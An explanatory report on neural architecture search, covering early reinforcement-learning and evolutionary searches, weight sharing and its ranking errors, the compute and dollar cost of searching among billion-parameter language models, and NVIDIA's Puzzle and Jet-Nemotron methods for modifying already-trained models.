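# Can neural architecture search scale to billion-parameter models, and what does its cost imply for self-improving AI?

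## What architecture search is and how it began

Neural architecture search uses a computer program to design neural networks. The program generates many designs, measures how well each performs at some task, and returns the best one it found. Google researchers brought the method to wide attention in 2016 and 2017, with networks that classified small pictures and predicted the next word of a text. Those networks had from a few million to a few tens of millions of parameters. Large language models have billions, and whether the method can design models that large depends mostly on cost.

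### Networks, parameters and training runs

A neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers into another through a series of steps called layers. A typical layer multiplies its input by a large table of numbers and then applies a simple operation, such as replacing every negative value with zero. The entries in these tables are the network's parameters. A layer that takes in 4,096 numbers and puts out 4,096 has about 17 million parameters.

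The parameters start out random, and a training run sets them. For a language model, the training data is text cut into tokens (pieces about as long as a short word). The network takes in a stretch of text and gives a probability for every possible next token. The loss measures how badly those probabilities fit the actual next token. An algorithm called gradient descent then calculates a small change to every parameter that would lower the loss, and applies all the changes at once. A training run repeats this step many thousands of times. A bigger network needs more arithmetic at each step, and more data needs more steps, so the total computation grows with both.

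A neural network's architecture is the kinds of layers it has, their sizes and how they connect, which somebody has to choose before training starts. Nearly all current large language models are transformers, in which text passes through a stack of similar blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which updates the numbers representing each token using those of other tokens, and a feed-forward layer, which processes each token separately. Architectural choices include the number of blocks, their width, and whether to replace attention in some blocks with a kind of layer that needs less computation. Ordinary gradient descent doesn't change these choices because it works by tiny adjustments, and the number of blocks, for example, can only change by whole numbers.

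The obvious way to find out which of two architectures is better is to train both and compare them. The need for this training explains almost everything about how much compute architecture search takes.

### The three parts of a search

The survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2018) divides any search into three parts. The search space is the set of architectures that the program may propose. The search strategy is the method for choosing which of them to evaluate next, and performance estimation means scoring each candidate.

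A search space that offers only two kinds of layer at each of 32 positions already contains more than four billion possible networks. A search can evaluate only a small fraction of them, and how many depends on how much compute each evaluation takes. The simplest way to evaluate a network is to train it fully and test it on data held back from training, but according to the survey, this takes enough compute to limit how many architectures a search can explore.

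### One loop of the original method

*Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (Zoph and Le, 2016) started the modern field. It used a small neural network, the controller, to write descriptions of other networks. Its main test was CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 pictures, each 32 pixels square, in ten classes. The candidates were convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image.

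In each turn of the loop, the controller designed a network layer by layer. For each layer it chose a filter height, then a filter width, then a number of filters, with four options for each, and it also chose which earlier layers fed into which later ones. Even without the choice of connections, this gives 64 options per layer, or about 69 billion possible six-layer networks. A program then built the network and trained it from scratch on 45,000 pictures for 50 epochs (passes over the full set). It measured the network's accuracy on 5,000 other pictures, and the cube of that accuracy became the controller's reward.

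The reward changed the controller through a standard rule of reinforcement learning, which is learning from a score instead of from correct answers:

change in the controller's parameters ∝ (R − b) × gradient of log P(design)

Here R is the reward, b is a running average of earlier results, and P(design) is the probability the controller gave to the design it wrote. If a design did better than the recent average, the rule made each of the choices behind it a little more likely next time, and if it did worse, less likely. The controller received only one number per finished training run, with no information about why a design was good.

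Zoph and Le ran this loop with 100 copies of the controller, each testing eight candidates, so 800 networks trained at once on 800 GPUs. After 12,800 candidates, they took the best one, tuned its training settings, and got an error rate of 4.47%. They then lowered the error rate to 3.65% by manually adding more filters to every layer. The hand-designed DenseNet had an error rate of 3.74%, and a leaner version had 3.46%, so the search had roughly matched human designers.

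They did the same for text, on a small dataset called Penn Treebank. The candidates were recurrent cells, the units of the language models that came before transformers. This space held about 6 × 10^16 cells, of which the controller tried 15,000, or one in four trillion. The best reached a perplexity of 62.4 where the previous record was 66.0. (Perplexity is a form of the loss: roughly, the number of equally likely words among which the model is still undecided. Lower is better.)

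### What the early searches cost

Zoph and Le report the 800 chips but not how long they ran, and later accounts disagree. *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2017) gives 28 days, which is probably the best figure because Zoph and Le both co-wrote that paper. A later survey, *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), gives two weeks. At 28 days the total is 22,400 GPU-days, which is also the figure in *From Federated Learning to Federated Neural Architecture Search* (2020). Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues print it as 22,400 GPU-*hours*, which must be a slip, since 800 chips would use that many in 28 hours. If all of that time went to the 12,800 image candidates, each took an average of 42 GPU-hours.

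In their 2017 paper, Zoph and colleagues tried to reduce the computation a search needs. Their controller designed only a "cell", a small module with a handful of operations, and a fixed recipe stacked copies of the cell into a network. During the search, the stacks were short and each candidate trained for only 20 epochs. The search tested 20,000 candidates in four days on 500 GPUs (450, according to the paper's appendix). That makes 2,000 GPU-days, or 2.4 GPU-hours per candidate, though the GPUs were also faster than the earlier ones. The team then stacked more and wider copies of the best cell into a network called NASNet and trained it on ImageNet, a set of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. NASNet classified 82.7% of the test images correctly, about 1.2 points more than the best published human design.

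Architecture search also works without reinforcement learning. In *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (2018), Real, Aggarwal and colleagues searched the same space of cells by evolution. Their program kept a population of 100 trained networks. At each step it drew 25 at random, copied the most accurate of these with one random change, trained the copy, added it to the population and removed the oldest member. A run of 20,000 candidates took 450 GPUs about seven days, or 3,150 GPU-days. Evolution found good designs sooner than reinforcement learning and ended at about the same accuracy, and both beat picking designs at random. The largest version of the resulting network, AmoebaNet-A, reached 83.9% accuracy on ImageNet. The comparison needed five runs of each of the three methods, so at that rate the whole experiment used roughly 47,000 GPU-days, even though each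 candidate network was small enough to train on one chip.

### Weight sharing

Earlier searches trained each candidate for hours to measure its accuracy, then discarded the parameters it had learned. Pham, Guan and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing*, pointed out that this was wasteful and introduced ENAS, which kept the parameters for later candidates to reuse.

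ENAS starts from one large network that contains every candidate in the search space. If a design has to pick one of five operations at some position, the large network holds all five there, each with its own parameters, and a candidate is a route through the network that uses one of them. Two candidates that both pick the 3×3 convolution at that position share its parameters. Training alternates between two phases. In one, the controller proposes candidates, and each proposal gets a single step of gradient descent on the shared parameters it uses. In the other, the shared parameters stay fixed while the controller learns from the accuracy of its proposals on small batches of held-out data. ENAS scores a candidate by running it on one batch, without training it separately. At the end, it retrains only the best-scoring design from scratch.

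This cut the compute needed for a search from thousands of GPU-days to less than one. On CIFAR-10, ENAS searched a space of about 10^11 networks for its cells in 11.5 hours on a single consumer graphics card. It reached an error of 2.89%, compared with 2.65% for NASNet.

Liu, Simonyan and Yang (2018), in *DARTS*, went a step further and did away with the controller. At every position their large network computes all the candidate operations and takes a weighted average:

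output = Σ w_o · o(x), with w_o = exp(α_o) / Σ exp(α_o′)

The α's are adjustable numbers, one per operation, and the formula turns them into weights that add up to one. An operation's share of the output can therefore change gradually, say from 24% to 25%, which lets gradient descent optimize the choice of architecture. The algorithm alternates between updating the network's parameters to lower the loss on training data and updating the α's to lower it on held-out data. At the end, it keeps the operations with the largest weights and discards the rest. The separate data matters, because when Liu and colleagues alternately fitted both sets of numbers to the same images, the resulting cell was worse than one found by random search.

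Liu and colleagues also retrained several of the earlier designs under their own settings, which allows a fairer comparison than the original papers do.

| Search | GPU-days | Candidates trained separately | GPU-hours per candidate | CIFAR-10 error when retrained by Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoph and Le | 22,400 | 12,800 | 42 | not retrained (3.65% as published) |
| Zoph and colleagues, NASNet-A | 2,000 | 20,000 | 2.4 | 2.83% |
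| Real and colleagues, AmoebaNet-A | 3,150 | 20,000 | 3.8 | 3.12% |
| Pham and colleagues, ENAS, eight runs | 4 | none | – | 2.91% |
| Liu and colleagues, DARTS, four runs | 4 | none | – | 2.76% |
| Random choice, best of 24 | 4 | 24 | 4 | 3.29% |

In the last row, twenty-four cells drawn at random, each trained for a while, gave a network within about half a percentage point of the best in the table. On Penn Treebank, the best of eight random cells reached a perplexity of 59.4, against 58.6 for the ENAS cell and 55.7 for DARTS. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign of how much the design of the search space matters, and that seems right. People had already filled the space with operations known to work, so a good part of the networks' performance came from those choices rather than from the search.

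### Why shared weights misrank candidates

Because ENAS shares weights, every candidate that uses the 3×3 convolution at a given position trains the same weights, even though the candidates do quite different things with its output. The shared weights end up working tolerably for all of them, but they suit each candidate less well than weights trained for it alone. *Understanding Neural Architecture Search Techniques* (2019) states that weight sharing keeps any single architecture from reaching its best performance.

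This would do no harm if every candidate lost the same amount, because a search only has to rank the candidates correctly. Ranking accuracy is usually measured with Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 for a reversed ranking through 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect ranking (*FairNAS*, 2019). If there are no ties, tau is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, so a tau of 0.6 means that 80% of pairs are in the right order.

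The published values are mostly well below that. For DARTS, *SGAS* (2019) compared the ranking during the search with the ranking after proper training and found a tau of 0.16 for the simpler version of the algorithm and −0.29 for the more exact one, which is worse than a random ranking. In a search over variants of BERT, an early transformer for text, *Analyzing and Mitigating Interference in Neural Architecture Search* (2021) reports a tau of 0.36, which rose to 0.49 after changes meant to reduce conflict between candidates. The ranking is also unstable. *Deeper Insights into Weight Sharing in Neural Architecture Search* (2020) followed one run through its last ten epochs and found that tau moved between 0.1 and 0.7, so the winner depended a good deal on when the search stopped. Some of the error is systematic. *How Does Supernet Help in Neural Architecture Search?* (2020), which covers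 five search spaces, found that shared weights favour big models, in some cases so much that the ranking followed size more closely than quality.

A noisy ranking can still be useful, though. In that same study, weight sharing clearly beat random search wherever the correlation was above 0.4. Bender, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Can weight sharing outperform random architecture search?*, found substantial gains over random search on some larger image tasks. How much weight sharing helps depends on the search space, and nobody can tell in advance which spaces suit it.

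Another way to save compute is to train each candidate separately but stop early. *Rankitect* (2023), an account of architecture search for ranking models at Meta, compared this method and weight sharing against full training on 28 billion examples. Shared weights ranked candidates better when data was very limited, but this advantage disappeared beyond about 200 million examples. Separate runs stopped at 3 billion examples had a tau of around 0.8. The engineers chose these runs over shared-weight scores, which took less compute but had a tau they put at about 0.6.

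### The cost identity

All of these searches obey the same piece of arithmetic:

search cost = number of candidates × cost of judging each one

With weight sharing, the compute needed to judge each candidate includes a share of the one large training run that serves them all. NASNet reduced the compute per candidate from 42 GPU-hours to 2.4, which made it possible to try more candidates than before. ENAS and DARTS reduced it to almost nothing but were less reliable. Sampling 24 random cells instead reduced the number of candidates, from 20,000 to 24, in a search space where most designs are decent.

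The candidates in these early experiments were small image classifiers or small language models, and judging each one took only hours on one chip. A model with billions of parameters takes far more computation to train. A search among such models can reduce the total computation by testing fewer candidates or by using less computation to judge each one. Researchers later tried the second approach by applying weight sharing to language models that were already trained.

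## The view that searching among full-size models costs too much

Many researchers think nobody can afford to search among large language models by training and comparing every candidate. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, wrote that developers can typically train a large model only once. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) describes a similar problem in architecture research, where noise hides the differences between designs at the sizes academics can afford, and systematic comparisons cost too much at industrial sizes. *ArchSpace* (2026), a proposal for a public archive of architecture experiments, adds that limited compute often confines academics to comparisons at a single small size.

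How strong this view is depends on how fast the price of a training run grows with the size of the model.

### The price of one candidate

Researchers count the computation in a training run in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. When a token passes through a network, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. Calculating how to change the parameters takes about twice as much work, another 4 FLOP per parameter. This gives a formula that the whole field uses:

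training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The formula leaves out the part of attention that compares tokens with one another. Le Scao, Wang and colleagues (2022) state in *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?* that this part can be ignored when twelve times the network's width is much larger than the number of tokens the network reads at once. The omitted part comes to about 1% for their model, BLOOM, but it is larger for narrow networks that read long texts.

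The number of tokens is a choice, and Hoffmann and colleagues worked out the best one. They trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and fitted a formula to the results:

loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. E is the loss that would remain if both were unlimited, and the other letters are fitted constants. For a fixed amount of computation, a bigger model leaves fewer tokens to train on, so the second term shrinks while the third grows. The loss is lowest when N grows in proportion to C^(β/(α+β)) and D in proportion to C^(α/(α+β)), where C is the total FLOP. The exponents came out at 0.46 and 0.54, and two other methods gave values even closer to one half. Parameters and tokens should therefore grow at about the same rate, and the best ratio stays near 20 tokens per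 parameter. Putting that into the first formula gives:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × N × 20N = 120 × N²

A model ten times as big takes a hundred times the computation. Hoffmann and colleagues' estimates closely match this ratio: 1.21 × 10^20 FLOP for a model with 1 billion parameters and 1.23 × 10^22 for one with 10 billion. Measured running times follow the same pattern at much smaller sizes. *Language Modeling by Language Models* (2025) reports 46 seconds for an optimized model with 14 million parameters and 3,258 seconds for one with 125 million, both at 20 tokens per parameter on the same machine. The larger model has nine times the parameters and took 71 times as long, compared with the 80 times predicted by the formula.

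Many developers train for much longer than this, because a small model with extra training is cheaper to run once it has many users. Meta's LLaMA-3 8B was trained on roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), which is 95 times the computation suggested by the 20-token rule. By contrast, *LLMForge* (2026), a search for small language models that run on users' own devices, trained 1,642 designs on only 655 million tokens each, less than the rule recommends, to keep the cost manageable. Short runs risk favoring designs that only learn quickly at the start. According to *Physics of Language Models*, state-space models, an alternative to attention, often look better early in training because they memorize fast, yet do poorly on complex reasoning.

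### What 1,773 candidates would cost

In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) give a formula for converting FLOP into dollars. They work with Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing power used for AI.

cost = FLOP / (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

Chips spend much of their training time waiting for data or for each other, so they achieve only a fraction of their peak speed, called utilisation. Denain and Wu assume a utilisation of 15% to 35% for pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from general text. They use a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour and a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second, which is that of Nvidia's H800 chip.

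The costs in the table below were calculated for this report, assuming that chip runs at 30% utilisation and costs $2 per GPU-hour. The number of candidates comes from *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), in which AI agents ran 1,773 experiments on models with 20 million parameters.

| Candidate | FLOP each | GPU-hours each | Cost each | Cost of 1,773 |
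|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 1.2 × 10^20 | 112 | $225 | $0.4 million |
| 7 billion parameters | 5.9 × 10^21 | 5,500 | $11,000 | $20 million |
| 70 billion parameters | 5.9 × 10^23 | 550,000 | $1.1 million | $2 billion |
| Frontier run | 5 × 10^26 | 470 million | $0.9 billion | $1.7 trillion |

The first three rows assume 20 tokens per parameter. The last row assumes a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP because companies rarely publish the real figures. For comparison, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, on 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. At 30% utilisation, that would be 1 to 4 × 10^26 FLOP.

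Using other values from Denain and Wu's ranges would change the cost in every row by the same factor. The highest utilisation and lowest price would cut each cost by about a third, while the lowest utilisation and highest price would triple it. The frontier search would then cost between $1.1 trillion and $5 trillion. No reasonable choice of inputs would change the overall pattern, because a candidate in the last row costs about four million times as much as one in the first.

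The formula's estimates also roughly match real training runs. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists about 6 million GPU-hours for Apertus-70B, an open model trained on about 15 trillion tokens. The formula gives 5.9 million. For the smaller Olmo 3.1, with 32 billion parameters and 6.1 trillion tokens, it gives 1.1 million, compared with an actual figure of about 1.4 million. Both models were trained on around 200 tokens per parameter, so they cost about ten times what they would have under the 20-token rule. At $2 per GPU-hour, training Apertus once would cost $12 million, and 1,773 such runs would cost $21 billion. Comparing designs under the conditions in which developers now train them would cost closer to $21 billion than to the $2 billion in the table.

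### Sparse models

The arithmetic so far assumes that every token uses every parameter, which isn't true of many recent models. A mixture-of-experts model replaces many of its feed-forward layers with sets of smaller networks, called experts, and a router picks a few experts from each set for each token. The others aren't run, so only the parameters active for each token add to the FLOP count.

DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active per token, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Counting only the active parameters, the formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, or 3.1 million GPU-hours at the speed assumed in the table. Counting all the parameters gives 56 million GPU-hours. DeepSeek (2024) reports 2.66 million GPU-hours for pre-training, so the active parameters are the right ones to count. DeepSeek did some of the arithmetic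 in a faster, less precise number format, which may explain why the true figure is a little lower. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) made a similar check with its own formulas and got 2.5 million GPU-hours, close to the 2.8 million that the entire training took.

Sparsity makes each candidate much cheaper to train than a dense model of the same total size, though the chips still have to hold all 671 billion parameters in memory. DeepSeek estimates that the full training cost $5.6 million, again at $2 per GPU-hour. A search over 1,773 models of this kind would cost about $10 billion.

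### Costs that the table leaves out

The table's costs cover one successful run per candidate, but real searches need more. Two runs of the same architecture with different random starting values end at slightly different losses. Averaging several runs divides this noise by the square root of their number, so halving it takes four runs. Each architecture may also need its own hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each step of gradient descent moves the parameters. A search that tried five learning rates for every candidate, with three runs of each, would multiply the table's costs by 15. A sensible search would do this only for its best candidates, so the true multiplier is probably much smaller.

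Few projects report how much compute they used on runs left out of their papers. *DeepLoop* (2026), a study of transformers that pass text through the same layers several times, is an exception. Its published language-model comparisons took about 3,700 GPU-hours, and unpublished exploratory experiments took another 7,000. Repeated training can use just as much. Training one model of each size in *Pythia* (2023), a family of models for research, took 136,070 GPU-hours. The project trained two versions of each and then had to retrain them all, which brought the total to 544,280. DeepSeek also warns that its $5.6 million training cost excludes earlier research and tests of architectures.

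Spending more also can't remove all of the delay, because a search that learns from its results has to finish one batch of candidates before it can design the next. Zoph and Le trained 800 candidates at once, so their 12,800 image networks took about 16 rounds. If each round lasted 90 days, the low end of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.5, the search would take four years, and the winning design could well be out of date by then. There aren't enough chips for rounds of that size either. Finishing 800 of the table's frontier runs in 90 days would need about 170 million chips, while Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world's total at the equivalent of around 20 million H100s.

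### How BLOOM's designers chose an architecture

The design of BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter language model that an international group of researchers released in 2022, shows how people choose an architecture by hand when they can afford only one full-size run. The group had 384 Nvidia A100 chips, the generation before the H100, for 18 weeks, or 1,161,216 GPU-hours. Le Scao and colleagues wrote that the costs ruled out an exhaustive exploration of possible models, so they tested a few promising variations, mostly on models with 1.3 billion parameters. They picked this size because the models were affordable but large enough to score above chance on the tests, and because the results had a reasonable chance of holding for a model with more than 100 billion parameters.

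Most of the test models were trained on 112 billion tokens, or 86 per parameter. By the formula, training one such model takes 8.7 × 10^20 FLOP, or about 2,400 GPU-hours at the speed the team expected for the full model. A budget of a million GPU-hours would therefore cover fewer than 500 of them, even if none of it went to training BLOOM itself.

The team changed one feature at a time and compared average accuracy on 27 language tasks, where guessing scores 33.3%. The best of four ways to handle token order was ALiBi, which weakens attention between distant tokens. It scored 43.7%, and the other three scored between 41.2% and 41.7%. Adding a normalization step near the input, which might have made training more stable, lowered accuracy from 43.5% to 42.2%. For the activation function in the feed-forward layers, SwiGLU scored 42.95% and GELU 42.79%, a gap small enough to be noise.

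The team chose GELU anyway, because SwiGLU seemed to run more slowly. They later found that a layer size that ran inefficiently on the chips had caused most of the slowdown, and they recommended SwiGLU for future models. For the shape of the full model, they timed 20 configurations but didn't train them to compare their losses. The winning design had 70 layers and ran 3% faster than a similar one with 82.

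Their choice of size looks worse in hindsight. Under an older scaling law (a formula that predicts loss from model size, data or compute), the best use of the budget was a model with 392 billion parameters trained on 165 billion tokens. The team treated this as an upper limit and settled on a smaller model with more data. Based on Hoffmann and colleagues' results, published at about the same time, the best choice would have been only 50 billion parameters and a trillion tokens. Le Scao and colleagues reply that they didn't have enough good multilingual text for that. Still, the difference is large, and a group with enough compute for only one full-size run can't try the other option.

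Even this modest amount of testing used much of the project's computing. *BLOOM* (2022), the report on the finished model, estimates that the final run caused about 37% of the project's computing emissions and work such as intermediate training runs and evaluation caused the rest. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) puts the cost of the whole project, including experiments, at about $3 million.

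### What companies spend on experiments

AI companies devote an even smaller share to final runs. Denain and Wu compared the cost of the final training runs behind released models with three companies' total spending on computing for research and development.

| Company | Spending period | R&D compute | Share for final runs | Other spending ÷ final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | 9.4 |
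| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | 3.4 |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | 7.1 |

The totals for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, come from documents the companies published when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu took the FLOP behind each released model from Epoch AI's database, or estimated it, and converted it into dollars with the formula above. They matched each company's spending with models released about three months later, since companies pay for the research before the release. Because nobody outside the companies knows the exact utilisation or prices, they repeated the calculation 50,000 times with values drawn from plausible ranges.

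These figures are rough. OpenAI's total comes from press reports about documents for investors, which included projections for the last months of 2024. Those reports gave $3 billion for training, plus $1 billion a year for research computing that OpenAI was spreading over "multiple years" in its accounts. Epoch AI assumed two years, which brings research to $2 billion and the total to $5 billion. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training may have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without MiniMax's video models, its share falls to about 12%. The shares also measure spending rather than FLOP. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do, because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the FLOP than of the spending.

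Cost still limits search among full-size models, even though all three companies already spend most of their research computing on something other than final runs. The last column of the table shows that if OpenAI had put the entire remainder into full-size experiments, it could have repeated its final runs about nine times. MiniMax could have done so three times. Only part of the remainder is available for testing architectures, because it also covers synthetic data and models that the companies never release. A company that wants to compare dozens of designs therefore has to do nearly all of the testing on much smaller models or with much shorter training.

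### Which searches are affordable

A search over 1,773 models with a billion parameters each costs $0.4 million, or about 0.3% of MiniMax's annual budget for research computing. MiniMax could afford the search even if noise and tuning made it 15 times as expensive. At 7 billion parameters, the search would cost $20 million, which is 14% of MiniMax's budget but only 0.4% of OpenAI's in 2024.

At 70 billion parameters, whether the search costs too much depends on the company and the year. The $2 billion would have taken about 40% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024, and it is nearly half of the $4.1 billion that Epoch AI gives for Anthropic in 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times the amount for 2025, though about half of its compute in 2025 went to serving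 users. A company of that size could now pay for the search if it thought the result was worth $2 billion.

The frontier search would cost $1.7 trillion, more than any company could pay. That is also more than the whole world invests in AI chips and data centres in a year, a figure Epoch AI expects to approach $1 trillion in 2026. The search would occupy all 20 million of the world's H100-equivalents for nearly five years. GPU-hours also became about 30% more expensive in the first months of 2026.

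The cost of a search grows with the square of model size, so a bigger budget allows a less than proportional increase in size. A budget of $100 million pays for 1,773 candidates of about 16 billion parameters each, and $1 billion pays for the same number at about 50 billion. OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, enough to make each candidate in a search about four times as big. Over roughly the same period, according to Epoch AI, the compute in frontier training runs was growing four- to five-fold a year, about as fast as OpenAI's total. If both keep growing at similar rates, the largest companies will be able to search among ever bigger models, but not among models as big as their newest ones.

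Training every candidate from scratch is therefore practical at a billion parameters for any well-funded laboratory, and at several billion for the richest. Whether they should depends on how much a better architecture would save them.

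## The view that search can start from a model already trained

An architecture search can start from a trained model instead of training every candidate from scratch, which gets too expensive beyond a few billion parameters. Researchers at the chip company NVIDIA use search to decide which parts of a large trained model to replace with parts that need less computation. They then train the modified model for a while to recover the performance it lost. Supporters say that architecture search already works at tens of billions of parameters. NVIDIA has published several downloadable models made this way.

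An early example was *LLaMA-NAS* (2024), which fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA2-7B once and then searched among the smaller networks inside it. These networks all reused the same weights, as in the weight-sharing searches of 2018. *Puzzle* (Bercovich, Ronen and colleagues, 2024) used a model ten times as big and allowed a much wider choice of changes.

### The options for each block

Puzzle keeps the transformer's stack of blocks and offers more efficient replacements for each block's attention and feed-forward layers. Its main test used Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a Meta model with 80 blocks.

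Attention layers are a natural target because of the memory they need when the model is in use. As the model generates text, each attention layer stores numbers called keys and values for every previous token in a key-value cache, so they don't have to be recomputed for each new token. The cache grows with the length of the text and the number of texts the chip handles at once, and the chip must reread it for every token it produces. The Llama model has eight sets of keys and values in each attention layer. Puzzle can keep all eight, merge them into four, two or one, replace the whole layer with a single matrix multiplication, or remove it.

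That makes six options for attention. The feed-forward layer has nine: its original width, six smaller widths from about 87% down to 10%, a single matrix multiplication, or no layer at all. Each block therefore has 6 × 9 = 54 versions, and the 80-block model has 54^80, or about 10^138. Each replacement must have inputs and outputs of the same length as the original's, so the pieces fit together in any combination.

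### Training the pieces separately

Nobody could train even a tiny fraction of 10^138 models, so Puzzle trains the replacement pieces instead. For example, a model with 32 blocks and ten options for each has 10^32 possible designs, but only 32 × 10 = 320 different pieces. If each piece can be trained separately, 320 short training jobs produce the pieces for every design.

To train a piece, Puzzle runs text through the original model and gives the replacement exactly the numbers that the original block received. Gradient descent then adjusts the replacement to bring its output closer to the original's:

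loss = MSE(original output, new output) / MSE(original output, 0)

MSE, the mean squared error, is the average of the squared differences. A loss of 0 means a perfect copy, and a loss of 1 means the piece does no better than outputting only zeros. The pieces also start from the original weights. For example, a narrower feed-forward layer keeps the channels that contributed most to the output, and merged keys and values start as averages of the old ones. Because no piece depends on another, they can all train in parallel, on about a billion tokens of text.

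Bercovich and colleagues further reduced the number of pieces to train by pairing each new attention layer with the original feed-forward layer, and each new feed-forward layer with the original attention layer. The number of training jobs per block then grows with the sum of the attention and feed-forward options instead of their product. A smaller Llama model with 32 blocks needed 448 training jobs instead of 2,304. By the same method of counting, the 70-billion-parameter model needs 880 instead of 4,320, since original and removed layers need no training.

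### Scoring the pieces and choosing a combination

Puzzle scores a piece by putting it into the otherwise unchanged original model and measuring how much the model's predictions change. It measures the change with KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of next-token probabilities agree and grows as they become more different. The score of a complete design is the sum of its pieces' scores, which takes less than a second to compute and doesn't require building the model.

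Puzzle also measures each piece's running time and memory use on the actual chip, because a FLOP count is a poor guide to real speed. The search is then a problem in arithmetic. For each block i it has to choose one option, so as to

minimize Σ damage(i, option)

subject to Σ memory(i, option) ≤ memory limit, and Σ time(i, option) ≤ time limit

This is mixed-integer programming, a standard method for problems in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. Here each option's unknown is 1 if the design includes that option and 0 if not. A free solver finds good answers within seconds. The cache's memory use depends on the number of texts the chip handles at once, so Bercovich and colleagues solve the problem for several values of that number and keep the best result.

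Suppose a model has two blocks, and together they may take 10 milliseconds:

| Option | Time | Damage in block 1 | Damage in block 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 ms | 0 | 0 |
| Half width | 5 ms | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Removed | 0 ms | 0.30 | 0.06 |

If each block gets 5 milliseconds, both have half width and the total damage is 0.07. Keeping block 1 whole and removing block 2 takes the same time and does slightly less damage, 0.06. The difference was much larger in the real model. A simpler method that started by dividing the time equally among the blocks produced a design that scored 70.7% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. The design from mixed-integer programming scored 78.4% at the same speed.

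The last step trains the whole assembled model by a form of distillation, which means training one network to reproduce the outputs of another. Before this step, each new block had received only the original model's activations as input, but in the assembled model it receives the slightly wrong outputs of the new blocks before it. The final training raised the MMLU score from 78.4% to 80.2%, compared with 81.7% for the original model.

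### Nemotron-51B and Nemotron-49B

The finished model, Nemotron-51B, has 51 billion parameters. Its middle blocks, 16 to 42, remain at full size, and the time savings come from the earlier and later blocks. On Nvidia's H100 chips it produced between 1.8 and 2.2 times as many tokens per second per chip as the original, depending on the length of the texts. It fits on one chip, whereas the original usually ran best when spread over four. Averaged over the benchmarks, it kept 98.4% of the original's accuracy. Its worst result was on a summarization test, where it kept 93%.

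The final training took 45 billion tokens, while Meta had used more than 15 trillion for the original. By the formula and prices from the previous section, training the new model takes about 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP, and running the original alongside it to supply the targets adds 0.6 × 10^22. The total is 19,000 GPU-hours, or $38,000. Training the pieces should add at most about a quarter to that. Training the original once on 15 trillion tokens would cost about $12 million at the same prices.

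Nemotron-49B was derived from a later 70-billion-parameter model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, under the same speed and memory limits as Nemotron-51B. Nemotron-51B had been trained only on texts of up to 8,000 tokens, and its accuracy dropped on texts longer than 64,000, so Bercovich and colleagues trained Nemotron-49B on another 10 billion tokens of long texts. On RULER, a test of how well models use long inputs, Nemotron-49B kept 98% of the Llama model's score at 64,000 tokens and 95% at 128,000.

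Nemotron-49B beat the original model on one test, Arena Hard, which is a set of difficult chat requests. It scored 82.1 after a short round of training on human preferences, while the original scored 71.7. Before that training it had scored 65.8, so the improvement came from the training and not from the architecture.

Puzzle also cut down a much bigger model, Llama-3.1-405B, to run 1.5 times faster while keeping 99.5% of its accuracy. NVIDIA developed the result further into a released model with 253 billion parameters.

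### Jet-Nemotron and the search for cheaper attention

Puzzle mostly shrinks or removes layers, whereas Gu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Jet-Nemotron*, started from a trained model and searched for a different kind of attention. Ordinary attention compares each token with every earlier one, so its computation grows with the square of the text's length. Linear attention compresses the earlier text into a fixed-size memory, so its computation grows only in proportion to the length, but it loses some detail. A hybrid model uses linear attention in most layers and ordinary attention in a few, which have to be chosen.

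Gu and colleagues started their method, PostNAS, with Qwen2.5-1.5B, a 28-layer model from Alibaba. They froze the feed-forward weights and added a linear alternative to the attention in every layer. They trained this network by weight sharing, picking ordinary or linear attention at random for each layer at every step. They then searched for the best layers in which to keep ordinary attention. Only two layers mattered much for MMLU, and two or three mattered for finding facts in a text, though these weren't always the same layers.

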